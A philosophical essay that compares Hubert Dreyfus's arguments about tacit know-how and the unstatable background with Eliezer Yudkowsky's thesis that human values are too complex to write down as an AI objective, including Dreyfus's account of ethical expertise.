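# Tacit know-how and the complexity of human value: two arguments that values cannot be written down

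## The two arguments and three meanings of "written down"

Two arguments lead to the conclusion that nobody can write down what human beings value. The older one comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising the first generation of artificial intelligence research in the 1960s. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that human understanding rests on bodily skills and shared practices that no one can turn into rules. The newer one comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founding writers, has argued since the 2000s that no simple formula could serve as the goal of a powerful AI system, because what people care about has too many separate parts.

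Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, but they can rarely say what rule they follow. They leave a gap at a cash machine and stand shoulder to shoulder in a crowded lift. On an empty beach, it is odd to lay a towel two metres from the only other bather, though two metres would be ample at the cash machine. The rules people suggest when pressed tend to fail quickly. "An arm's length" fails in the lift, and "an arm's length unless it is crowded" fails with a stranger who has just fainted. Similarly, people teasing a friend stop at a certain look, or at a laugh that comes slightly late, and would struggle to describe either. These are small matters of manners, but they involve values, since standing too close to someone is one way of failing to respect them.

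### Know-how and tacit knowledge

The usual terms for this gap come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing that something is the case (that Paris is in France, that bishops move diagonally) from knowing how to do something. He was attacking the idea that a person who acts intelligently must first consult a rule and then obey it. One of his examples was the wit, who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but can't give a recipe for them. Ryle added that consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so the theory would require a second rule for consulting the first, a third for consulting the second, and so on. The same regress appears in Dreyfus.

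Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know without putting it into words. He summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face from thousands but cannot say how they do it.

His other well-known example, the bicycle, complicates the slogan. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn holds the bicycle up. For a rider who leans at an angle θ and travels at speed v, the curvature of the balancing turn is g tan θ / v², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists do not know this rule, and nobody has learned to ride by studying it. "Tacit" therefore covers both knowledge that its owner has not put into words although somebody else could, and knowledge that nobody could put into words, and it is easy to confuse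 the two. Even where the words exist, they may not give the reader the skill.

### Dreyfus and the background

Early AI researchers bet, in effect, that all of common sense, like riding a bicycle, has an underlying theory that somebody could extract. Their programme, symbolic AI, stored facts about the world as symbols and had a computer combine them by formal rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, proposed that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They meant that any intelligent system will prove on analysis to be manipulating symbols, and that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show intelligence.

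Marvin Minsky's 1973 proposal illustrates what the bet meant for social life. He wanted to represent a stereotyped situation, such as going to a child's birthday party, with a data structure he called a frame. The top levels of the frame hold what is always true of such parties. The lower levels are slots containing default guesses until the program learns the particulars. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, traces the confidence behind the bet to Leibniz, who observed that the skills of the trades were mostly unwritten. He saw no obstacle to writing them up, since practice was "at bottom just another theory more complex and particular".

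Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its new AI programme, headed by Newell and Simon. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that they were on completely the wrong track. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compares AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt persuaded them that they would one day turn lead into gold. Its epigraph is a passage in which Pascal describes a kind of judgement that works "tacitly, naturally, and without technical rules".

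He argued that the symbols left out the background, meaning the shared skills, habits and practices that people rely on without stating them, and that make anything they do state intelligible. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter who picks up a hammer exercises a skill in a setting of other tools, purposes and people's roles, without needing to hold that setting in mind as a list of facts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that common sense as a whole might be this sort of know-how, which they described as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how typical ones behave and how to respond, without any theory of liquids.

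White's *Hubert Dreyfus* describes this skilled, embodied dealing with the world, or "skillful coping", as Dreyfus's model case of human intelligence, and traces it to Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. Dreyfus developed the bodily side of this idea gradually. In 1965 he gave only a footnote to Merleau-Ponty's view that the body plays a crucial part in intelligent behaviour, and declined to defend it there.

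In a 1992 passage quoted in a review of his collected essays, *Background Practices*, Dreyfus called the background "a kind of knowing-how rather than a knowing-that". He added that at the deepest level it lies in social skills rather than in concepts, beliefs and values. If so, politeness or fairness, as things people can name and discuss, would rest on those skills, and a list of values, however long, would leave out what people need to understand it.

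### Yudkowsky and the objective

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI system's objective, the quantity that its designers build or train it to make as large as possible, also called a utility function or reward function. A chess program's objective can be one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. That objective is complete, because chess has no other purpose that the program could neglect. But the objective of a system that acts in the wider world can leave out things that matter. The standard example is a very capable machine whose objective counts paperclips and gives no weight to anything else. Alignment researchers use it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

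That thesis alone does not make a well-behaved machine hard to build. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity of value* that if the right goal could be defined almost as briefly as a machine that maximises diamonds, a programmer might have little trouble encoding it. His further claim, the complexity of value, is that no description that short exists. He also worries that value is fragile, so that an objective missing a small part may produce an outcome worth almost nothing.

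Yudkowsky measures the difficulty by the number of bits in the shortest program that would do the job, and bodies and cultures play no role in that measurement. Dreyfus instead thought the difficulty lay in the kind of thing people were trying to write down. Someone could accept either diagnosis and reject the other.

### What the two traditions know of each other

Alignment researchers have read Dreyfus chiefly as a forecaster. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announces a journal article on five famous predictions about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Kaj Sotala was a researcher there when he wrote the article with Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The three had earlier posted the part on Dreyfus as *AI prediction case study 2* on LessWrong, the forum that also hosts Yudkowsky's text on complexity.

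Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh classed Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no visible expertise in AI, which they thought made his 1965 paper more impressive. He had predicted that optimism about AI would fade and that ambiguity in language would give computers great trouble, and had noticed that people recognise objects by largely unconscious processes. They judged him "right for the right reasons", but thought he went too far when he wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. By the time of their assessment, digital computers had beaten every human at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They were not persuaded by his later protest that he had never called such achievements impossible.

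Readers of the post argued about how much credit Dreyfus deserved. One called him a "professional naysayer" who answered "never" to every question about machines, and compared him to a classifier that scores 75 per cent by assigning every case to the more common of two classes. A defender replied that the paper had given correct explanations as well as correct predictions, at a time when most experts in the field disagreed. The objection gives some reason to doubt Dreyfus's skill at prediction, but it doesn't count against his explanations, which have to be judged separately from his record.

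Nobody in that exchange asked whether Dreyfus's reasons for expecting programs to fail at everyday language are also reasons to expect an AI's objective to miss what people value. Yudkowsky draws on the moral philosopher William Frankena and the theory of data compression, and mentions neither Dreyfus nor Heidegger. Dreyfus published his main books on AI between 1972 and 1992, before there was an alignment literature to answer. Neither side seems to have compared the two arguments directly, and a comparison has to begin with vocabulary that suits both.

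### Short statements, explicit rules and learned encodings

"Written down" is the phrase that most needs sorting out, because it can mean at least three things.

A *short statement* is a few sentences or a small program. "Maximise pleasure", a formula associated with Jeremy Bentham, is a short statement of what is valuable. "Stand an arm's length away" is a short statement of how far to stand from a stranger.

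*Explicit rules* can run to any number of sentences, as long as one person could state them and another could follow them. A tax code counts, and so would a ten-volume manual of personal distance with chapters on lifts, beaches and people who have fainted. Leibniz had such rules in mind for the trades, and Minsky hoped to store them in frames. It matters that another person can follow the rules, because a manual that works only for readers who already have a feel for how close is too close has not captured the skill.

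A *learned encoding* is any finite physical record that carries the ability, whether or not anyone can read it. For example, a neural network can be trained to tell photographs with cats from photographs without them. Its makers adjust the strengths of the connections between its units, over many examples, until it gives the right answers, and they never write a rule for cats. The result is a file of numbers that anyone can copy, but a reader would find nothing in it that resembles a definition of a cat. The wiring of a brain is also a learned encoding.

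The three meanings are nested. A short statement of human values is a small set of explicit rules, and explicit rules can be stored in a physical record. Denying that human values can be held in any physical record, even a learned encoding, rules out the other two meanings as well, while denying that they have a short statement leaves the other two open. Much therefore depends on which meaning Dreyfus ruled out and which Yudkowsky did.

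Yudkowsky seems to rule out a short statement of human values, since he writes that a list of the things people value would not fit in one page of Python code. He also thinks that coding these values by hand would be at least as hopeless as hand-coding a rule that recognises cats, which counts against explicit rules, at least as a practical project. He does not rule out a learned encoding. His thesis applies to an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, "without further looking at humans", and one of the remedies he names is to have the machine learn values from people.

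Dreyfus is harder to place. In 1965 he granted that the brain presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, that someone could in principle write the equations for it, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them. He thought this should not encourage AI researchers, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. A computer that did solve them would be processing facts about chemistry, which is different information from what the brain itself processes. Still, by granting that a computer could solve the equations in principle, he apparently also granted that a learned encoding is possible in principle.

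By 1988 the brothers had welcomed neural networks as a sign that intelligent behaviour may need no theory. They doubted, though, that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had a body like ours that can be hurt. They also suggested that the smallest unit worth analysing might be a whole organism at home in a whole culture. If so, even a perfect record of somebody's brain might not capture everything that person knows how to do, because some of the skill would depend on the person's body and the people around them.

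## Why Dreyfus held that the background cannot become rules

Dreyfus's case against rules begins with relevance. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, believed that a program would have common sense once it held a few million facts about objects and their uses. Dreyfus (2007) replied in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the real problem was knowing which facts mattered in the situation at hand, not storing them. Someone making tea in a kitchen knows the colour of the walls and the capital of France, and easily ignores both.

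### Three levels of a birthday party

Minsky meant his frames to solve this problem. A frame for a child's birthday party marks presents, cake and games as relevant and leaves out the colour of the ceiling. But a program must establish that it is at a party before it can use the party frame, and Dreyfus argued that it needs another frame to do that.

Suppose a household robot has a party frame, which includes the rule that guests give presents to the birthday child. The robot has to recognise parties to apply the rule, so its programmers add a frame that looks for several children, balloons and a cake with candles. This works in the family's living room, but it also matches the local bakery on a Saturday morning, where the robot gives the present to the baker's daughter. The programmers then add a frame for telling shops from homes, since shops have tills, price labels and somebody taking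 money. At the next party the children are playing shop with a toy till and paper price labels, and the robot mistakes the party for a shop. A frame for telling play from the real thing would fix this, but it would fail when a game turns into a real quarrel.

These frames are not hard to write, but each relies on features, such as a till, whose significance depends on the situation the robot is trying to identify. Dreyfus concluded that any program of this kind would be caught in a regress, needing frames to recognise the relevant facts, further frames to recognise the relevant frames, and so on.

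Brey finds the same problem in the word "hot," which can mean either high in temperature or peppery, so a program needs a rule for choosing between the two. The rule might be to choose "peppery" whenever the text is about a spicy dish. But a text about spicy Mexican dishes can still use the word for temperature, so that rule needs another rule for its exceptions. Today's language models handle such cases easily, though nobody gave them rules for doing so.

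The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of lecture notes, describes a related regress about the features themselves, which it attributes to Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants will mention leaves, bark, green and oval. Applying it takes rules for recognising leaves and bark, which mention further features, and so on. For anyone to apply the plant rule, people must recognise something without a rule. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* then asks why people should not simply recognise plants. One answer is that eyes contain cells that respond to particular wavelengths of light but none that respond to plants, so it could matter a good deal where the regress stops. But it has to stop somewhere, which is enough to show that recognition without rules is possible.

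### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a difficulty in logic. Despite the name, it is not about Minsky's frames. A program that reasons about an action needs information about what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes. If someone moves a cup, the walls keep their colour and the cat stays in the garden. A programmer who tried to list everything that moving a cup does not affect would never finish.

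Dreyfus used the term "frame problem" more broadly. When something in the world changes, a program has to determine which of its stored facts still hold and which need checking, and it can't go through all of them every time. This problem of keeping up with a changing situation differs from the regress of frames, which concerns identifying what kind of situation it is.

Dreyfus's example is a classroom teacher, who opens a window if the room gets too warm. The teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the chalk marks on the board, and takes for granted that writing on the board does not affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". On his account, an experienced teacher responds to a change only if changes like it have turned out to matter before, and treats everything else as unchanged.

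Changes of context are harder to capture in rules. People who bet on horses usually consider the horse's age, the jockey, past performance and the competition. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Experienced bettors see that such a fact matters when they come across it, though nobody had listed it beforehand. Dreyfus argued that anything can turn out to be relevant to anything else, so a programmer can't list the relevant facts in advance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation, conceded the difficulty in 1983. He wrote that if someone like Dreyfus asked why a digital computer should be a plausible mechanism for judgements that draw on everything a person believes, "the answering silence would be deafening".

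AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by building micro-worlds, artificial settings in which the designer decided beforehand which few features could matter. One well-known program obeyed English commands about a world of blocks. Its successors were supposed to handle larger worlds, which would eventually combine into the everyday one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the everyday world had to come first, because the world of business or the theatre is a local elaboration of a common world that people already share. Understanding a theatre ticket, for instance, takes some grasp of money, evenings out and pretending, none of which a micro-world of tickets and seats would contain.

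### Responding without an inner model

Dreyfus held that people cope without searching a store of facts, and he took his explanation from Merleau-Ponty, who thought that learning changes how things look to the learner. Someone who has learned their way around a city does not consult a map in the head, because the right turning now looks like the way home. Dreyfus used the word "solicitation" for the way a situation draws someone to act. A stuffy room draws a teacher to the window, and a person leaving a room goes out without first noticing a door and recalling what doors are for. Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, gives more ordinary cases, such as eating with cutlery, walking over uneven ground, and shifting in a chair during a conversation.

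This learning works by feedback. When a situation does not call for one clear response, or the response goes badly, the learner begins to tell apart situations that used to seem alike, which then call for more finely adjusted responses. People also correct themselves without knowing what they are aiming at. Someone whose companion stands too close feels a slight tension and edges back until it goes away, without needing to know the proper distance.

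In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers argued that experts can tell apart far more situations than they have words for. They thought that an expert's categories, most of which have no names, resisted full description. Masís discusses the book at length in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*.

Dreyfus did not think it was enough for a machine to do without an inner model. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built mobile robots that kept checking their sensors and stored no description of their surroundings. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi classified things by their role in the action, for example as a block close enough to kick. Dreyfus counted both as advances, and Agre had drawn openly on Heidegger. But the robots responded only to fixed features of their environment,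 as ants do. A rule dictated each of Pengi's responses, and the program learned nothing. Neither system met a situation in which something new became relevant, so Dreyfus thought both had sidestepped the frame problem.

Dreyfus's evidence for solicitation is mostly a description of what skilled activity is like from the inside, which cannot settle what the brain is doing, so he also drew on the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in rabbits as they learned smells. Freeman found that a smell goes with a pattern of activity across the whole olfactory bulb, and that when a rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly. He concluded that there are no fixed representations in the rabbit's brain. This counts against the idea that memory stores each fact separately. But findings about smell in rabbits are weak evidence about how a guest behaves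 at a party, and one could still call a pattern that reliably goes with carrots a representation of carrots, though a spread-out and changeable one.

### A web of beliefs or a set of skills

An opponent can accept most of this and still hope for a complete description. Both sides agree that facts make sense only as part of a larger whole, a view called holism. In *Holism and Hermeneutics* (1980) and *Being-in-the-World* (1991), his commentary on Heidegger, Dreyfus distinguished two versions. According to theoretical holism, the whole is a web of beliefs, most of which people have never noticed they hold. According to practical holism, it consists of skills and practices, and people can have beliefs only because they have these skills.

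At a birthday party, a child who unwraps a toy she already owns is expected to look pleased. A theoretical holist says she believes, without ever having thought about it, that showing disappointment hurts guests and that a certain amount of delight will spare them. There may be an enormous number of such beliefs, but a person could state each one. A practical holist says she learned to do this by watching others and making mistakes, and that the beliefs come from an adult describing her behaviour afterwards. If the practical holist is right, even a complete list of these beliefs would leave out the skill.

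Dreyfus's chief example of a theoretical holist was Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher. Husserl held that even the unnoticed background works through implicit beliefs, and that a philosopher could step back and describe them all. He spent twenty-five years trying to spell out how people represent everyday objects, found that he had to include more and more of their common sense, and finally called the work an "infinite task". Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw Minsky starting on the same task without knowing its history. But theoretical holists also expect the list of beliefs to be extremely long, so Husserl's failure to finish it fits their view as well as Dreyfus's.

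Other scholars, including Lotz and Masís, think that Dreyfus misread Husserl. In *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality* (2016), Lotz argues that Husserl gave the lived body a central place in practical activity and that Dreyfus misunderstood his account of background awareness. Even if they are right, the misreading matters more to the history of philosophy than to Dreyfus's argument, since someone else could hold the view he attributed to Husserl.

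According to Dreyfus, practical holism limits even a sympathetic philosopher like Heidegger, who could point out background practices only to people who already shared them. He could not spell them out in terms so definite and context-free that any rational being could learn them from the description or a computer could represent them. Similarly, a guide to looking pleased would be useful to readers who already know roughly how a disappointed face affects a guest.

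Heidegger also rejected the idea that attaching values to a bare list of facts could repair it. Saying that a hammer has the function of hammering leaves out nails, building and the skill of using a hammer. In Dreyfus's account, values attached this way are just more meaningless facts. Heidegger was writing about tools, but his objection seems to apply to an AI objective that scores situations described in advance, because whoever wrote the descriptions has already decided what can matter.

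### Hidden rules

The most natural objection is that skills run on rules that people do not know they are following. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", and few of them could state the rule. Brey separates two claims that this objection tends to confuse. The psychological claim is that human minds work by applying formal rules. The epistemological claim is that formal rules could reproduce what people do, however people do it. Cyclists do not calculate the curve that will keep them upright, but a robot could do so and balance just as well. The epistemological claim could therefore still be true if the psychological one were disproved, and Brey regards Dreyfus's attack on the epistemological claim as his most important.

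Dreyfus's arguments against the psychological claim are not very strong. Skilled people are not aware of any rules, but we would expect that if the rules are unconscious. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that attempts to write down the everyday physics of liquids and solids either presuppose more common sense or produce formulas too complicated to be in a child's mind. But nobody can tell by introspection how complicated the unconscious workings of a child's mind are. Even infants convert light on the retina into a scene full of objects, which is also very complicated.

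The regress also does not rule out unconscious rules. A computer's processor carries out an instruction without needing a further rule for doing so, because its circuits are built to do it. Nerve cells might apply rules in the same way. The regress counts against the idea that understanding consists entirely of rules, each of which has to be applied with understanding.

Dreyfus answered this in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) by pointing out that differential equations describe how the planets move, but the planets do not solve equations as they orbit the sun. The brain could be lawful in the same sense without following rules about parties or hammers. And like Brooks's robots, a mechanism with built-in rules that respond automatically to fixed features has no way to detect that something new has become relevant.

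From this point on, the dispute is largely empirical. It is about whether some set of rules about fixed features can cover the situations people actually meet. Dreyfus's evidence was symbolic AI's record of failure, including the decades spent on Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer. That record is a reason to expect more failure, but it doesn't prove that success is impossible.

### Know-how as knowledge of facts

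Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject the distinction on which practical holism depends. They argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that one can ride that way. If they are right, all skill is knowledge of facts, and facts seem like things people can write down.

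Ryle's regress seems to count against the view that know-how is knowledge of facts, since it was meant to show that intelligent action cannot always depend on first considering a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the standard replies. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that people leaving a room turn the knob and push the door quite automatically, using their knowledge that this will open it without putting the fact to themselves in words. If knowledge can guide action directly, the regress never starts. Also, if using one's knowledge of a fact always required a further skill, then using a skill presumably would too, and Ryle's own account would face a regress.

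Dreyfus uses almost the same example as Ginet, and both agree that people go through doors without thinking about them. Ginet concludes that people can act on knowledge of facts without thinking, while Dreyfus concludes that such knowledge is not involved. We cannot decide which of them is right from how it feels to leave a room.

Stanley and Williamson face a more serious difficulty. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and so knows a relevant fact, but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that to know how to swim, the beginner must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from knowing it by watching. Several critics find this notion obscure, and one suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*,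 maintains that Stanley and Williamson have given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that the beginner lacks knowledge of a way to swim given their body as it is now, before any training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case against this from Ephraim Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if thrown into the pool.

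Carlotta Pavese suggests that a practical mode of presentation might be like a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular system can already perform. Anyone who represents swimming in this way can swim, because they can carry out every part and put the parts together.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a swimmer's know-how is knowledge of a fact, written instructions can fail to convey it. Just as a program is useful only to a system that already has the basic operations, a manual is useful only to a reader who already has the basic skills. The swimmer may know that "this is a way to swim", but reading that sentence doesn't teach anyone to swim, because the reader must also grasp "this" in the practical way. Dreyfus could therefore accept their theory of what know-how is and still deny that a text can pass the background on to someone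 who lacks it.

### Unstated or unstatable

The strongest objection to the regress argument is logical. Dreyfus shows that applying any set of rules R depends on some skill s that R does not state (∀R ∃s). He needs a single skill that no set of rules states (∃s ∀R), and the first claim does not imply the second. Every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number. Likewise, the robot's programmers always had another frame to write, and nothing in the example prevented them from writing it.

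Ryle used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to illustrate the gap between accepting a rule and applying it. A student accepts that if it is raining the street is wet, and that it is raining, but fails to conclude that the street is wet. The teacher adds the premise that if both of those statements are true, the street is wet. The student accepts this too and still does not draw the conclusion. Ryle inferred that knowing a rule of inference is being able to do something, and that no additional information can replace that ability. That seems right, but the rule the student cannot use is one of the easiest in logic to state, so needing a skill to apply a rule does not make the skill impossible to describe.

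Dreyfus therefore needs other support for his claim that the background cannot be stated. The open-endedness of relevance supports it less than it seems to. No finite list could cover everything that might affect a horse race, but the bettor who sees why the goldenrod matters has a finite brain, so a finite system can recognize what is relevant.

The expert's unnamed categories are more promising. One could coin names for them, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus considered a version of this idea for neural networks. In a trained network of simple on-off units, each unit responds to a certain set of input patterns. If someone invents a word for each set, the whole network can be described as a system of rules about "highly abstract features". They denied that this would amount to a theory of the skill. If the network learns one more association, they said, some units will respond to different patterns,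 so the invented words never named lasting features of the subject. This objection is less decisive than they supposed, because a description can be accurate when it is written even if it later goes out of date.

Whether a description counts as rules depends on who could use it. A patient person could run a neural network by doing its arithmetic with pencil and paper, and would learn nothing about birthday parties. The rules that Dreyfus thought impossible described a situation in terms of features that people can pick out and act on. If a rulebook used ten thousand invented words, each of which the reader could learn only by working through hundreds of examples, the reader would learn the skill from the examples. Such a book would hardly count as explicit rules, which one person states and another follows. Dreyfus did not prove that no better rulebook exists, but he gave good reasons to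 doubt it, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who claims to have one.

### What a successful machine would need

This argument did not rule out every possible machine. The brothers welcomed neural networks in 1988, but they worried mainly about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases as the same type as those it trained on, and there is more than one way to decide what counts as the same. The number after 1, 2 and 4 could be 8, if each number is double the last, or 7, if the gaps grow by one. The brothers noted that such puzzles on intelligence tests have more than one answer, but that people mostly agree on which is reasonable. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have generalised well, but in a way that no human would.

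Designers can prevent this by restricting the generalisations a network can make, but the network then reflects the designer's judgement about one context and has no common sense to apply in others. Brey gives the example of somebody who has only eaten apples indoors and has to work out whether they are also edible outside. The Dreyfus brothers suggested that, to generalise as people do, a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain, as well as a humanlike body and needs.

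By 2007 Dreyfus had in mind Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain. Freeman held that the brain jumps between distinct states and that a digital computer could therefore model it, and he had programmed such a model. Dreyfus accepted this, retreating from his 1965 suggestion that intelligent machines might have to be non-digital. He also proposed adding a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, to explain how the rabbit gets from wanting a carrot to eating it.

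Things matter to an animal because of its needs, its size and the way it moves, and to a person also because of their culture and view of themselves. A programmer modeling the brain would therefore also have to model a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Without these, the brain model could not register a warm room as stuffy or a duplicate present as awkward. Dreyfus thought there was no chance of building supercomputers that contained detailed models of human bodies and brains.

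A machine may not need all of this. Brey complains that Dreyfus never made clear whether intelligence always requires a body or requires one only to develop. People who lose the use of their limbs can still reason abstractly, so the stronger claim is implausible for at least some kinds of thought. Gehrman and Schwenkler (2020) present Dreyfus as holding that human intelligence is primarily practical and that theorising is only one kind of doing, which explains why he cared so much about the body. Even so, a machine could conceivably learn to predict what people find stuffy or awkward without having those reactions itself. Dreyfus's reasons bear mainly on whether things would matter to the machine. Language models, which have no bodies, are an obvious test of how far prediction alone can go.

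So Dreyfus's argument gives strong grounds to doubt that explicit rules, and therefore any short statement, could capture the background, but it does not prove that they can't. A learned encoding might still capture it, provided that the encoding covers a body and a culture as well as a brain.

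## From skill to values: Dreyfus on ethical expertise

The argument about frames and birthday parties concerns intelligence in general. Dreyfus came to ethics later, almost by accident. In *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996), he recalls hearing the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas say in a discussion group at Berkeley that men were morally more mature than women. Habermas was relying on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that the most mature people decide what is right by applying universal principles. This looked to Dreyfus like the view of the mind he had been attacking in AI.

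Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart replied in *What Is Moral Maturity?* (1990). Their *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991) sets out the case at length, starting from behaviour that moral philosophers tend to skip. People notice that someone is embarrassed and change the subject, or see a child in danger and grab its hand, without first making a judgement. The brothers argue that if their general account of skill is right, and if behaving well is a skill, then we should expect moral learners to begin with rules and later leave them behind.

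### From novice to expert

The account of skill grew out of a grant from the US Air Force, where one officer doubted that pilots could learn to handle emergencies by memorising rules. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus knew nothing about flying, so Stuart reflected on how he had learned to drive and to play chess, and the brothers arrived at five stages of skill. They replaced the driving examples with flying ones before handing in their report.

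A novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out without experience. A learner driver changes gear at ten miles an hour, and a new chess player memorises a value for each piece and makes every exchange that gains points. These rules often fail. The car stalls on a hill, and the chess player falls for every sacrifice. The moral novice, probably a child, follows the rule "never lie". In Dreyfus's example, when someone who is very ill asks "do I look bad?", the novice says yes.

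Advanced beginners have learned from examples to recognise things that nobody has defined for them, such as the sound of a straining engine or a weakness on the king's side of a chessboard. Their teachers can now give them looser rules, which the brothers call maxims, such as "change down when the engine sounds strained". That maxim is useless to someone who has never heard the sound. In ethics, the learner might decide to lie only when the truth would seriously hurt somebody, which takes some feel for what hurts people. Lying spares the patient's feelings, but it is the wrong choice if she is asking to decide whether to send for her son.

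With more experience, learners notice more than they can handle. Competent performers cope by choosing a plan and attending only to what matters for it. A competent chess player who decides to attack the king stops worrying about pieces that the attack does not need. Nobody can supply rules for choosing the plan, so the player invents some and finds that each works only some of the time. Mistakes now upset the player, and the brothers think that this emotional involvement makes further progress possible. They do not work out the middle stages for ethics, but the analogy can be extended. A competent visitor might decide outside the sickroom to keep the patient cheerful, choose every word accordingly, and feel ashamed afterwards when she realises that the patient had wanted to talk about dying.

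Proficient performers no longer choose a plan, because they immediately see what matters in a situation, but they still have to work out what to do. A proficient driver on a wet bend senses that the car is going too fast, then considers whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. A proficient visitor would see at once that the patient wanted to talk about dying, but would hesitate over how to begin.

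An expert responds as soon as they perceive the situation. The driver's foot lifts off the accelerator, and a grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality. The expert visitor answers, truthfully or not, without consulting a rule about whether to tell the truth. Dreyfus concluded that a trustworthy person does what is appropriate, which sometimes means being evasive or lying.

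Rules therefore work like the stabilisers on a child's bicycle, a comparison that Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, reports from Dreyfus's later writing. Moral learning fits this comparison less well than driving does. Most people first encounter a gearbox and the rules for using it on the same day, but a child spends years among people who comfort, scold and forgive each other before anyone tells them never to lie. The Dreyfus brothers admit in a note that learners must pick up a great deal of skill by imitation and by trial and error before they can use any rule. If so, the rules of the novice stage also depend on a background.

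### Gilligan against Kohlberg

Kohlberg divided moral development into three levels. At the lowest, people try to satisfy their needs and avoid punishment. In the middle, they conform to what others do and follow fixed rules. At the highest, they derive their decisions from universal principles. He tested people with dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his wife's life but that he cannot afford. The men whom Kohlberg classed as mature tended to say he should steal it, on the grounds that the right to life is more basic than the right to property.

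The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that this scale misjudged people who approached the problem differently, many of them women. One of them, Amy, considered that the wife would still need her husband, and looked for a way to deal with the druggist without breaking off relations with him, rather than ranking the two rights. Gilligan distinguished a perspective of justice from a perspective of care, and warned that she was not generalising about either sex.

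The brothers' scale reverses the ranking. Someone who steps back from a situation and applies a principle is doing what beginners do. Gilligan found that women tended to ask for missing information about the people in such dilemmas, or to supply it themselves. This looks like the way an expert deliberates, by examining the case until one response seems right. The brothers think Gilligan weakened her discovery when she tried to state the principle behind Amy's answer. When she asked her intuitive subjects for their principles, they offered banalities, such as wanting to make the world a better place. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say this is to be expected, since no rule explains a chess master's move either.

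But the interviews are weak evidence for either side. Hardly anyone has faced many dilemmas like Heinz's and seen how their choices turned out. The Dreyfus brothers themselves say that experts have to fall back on principles in situations unlike any they have known, such as deciding who gets a place in a lifeboat, so what people say about Heinz may reveal little about how they treat a sick relative. The brothers' better argument is that Habermas has the burden of explaining why ethics should develop in the opposite direction from every other skill.

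### McDowell on what a kind person knows

A similar view of goodness had already appeared in academic moral philosophy, drawing on Aristotle and Wittgenstein rather than Heidegger. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person's knowledge as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception. Kind people may not have the word "kind", and may think of what they do simply as "the thing to do".

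This sensitivity must extend beyond other people's feelings. A teacher who raises one pupil's mark to prevent tears is being unfair to the rest of the class, and a properly kind person would see that fairness matters more here. Since any two virtues can bear on the same situation, McDowell concludes that someone who fully has one virtue must have them all. A good upbringing instils a single complex sensitivity, and "kindness" and "fairness" are names for similarities among the actions it produces.

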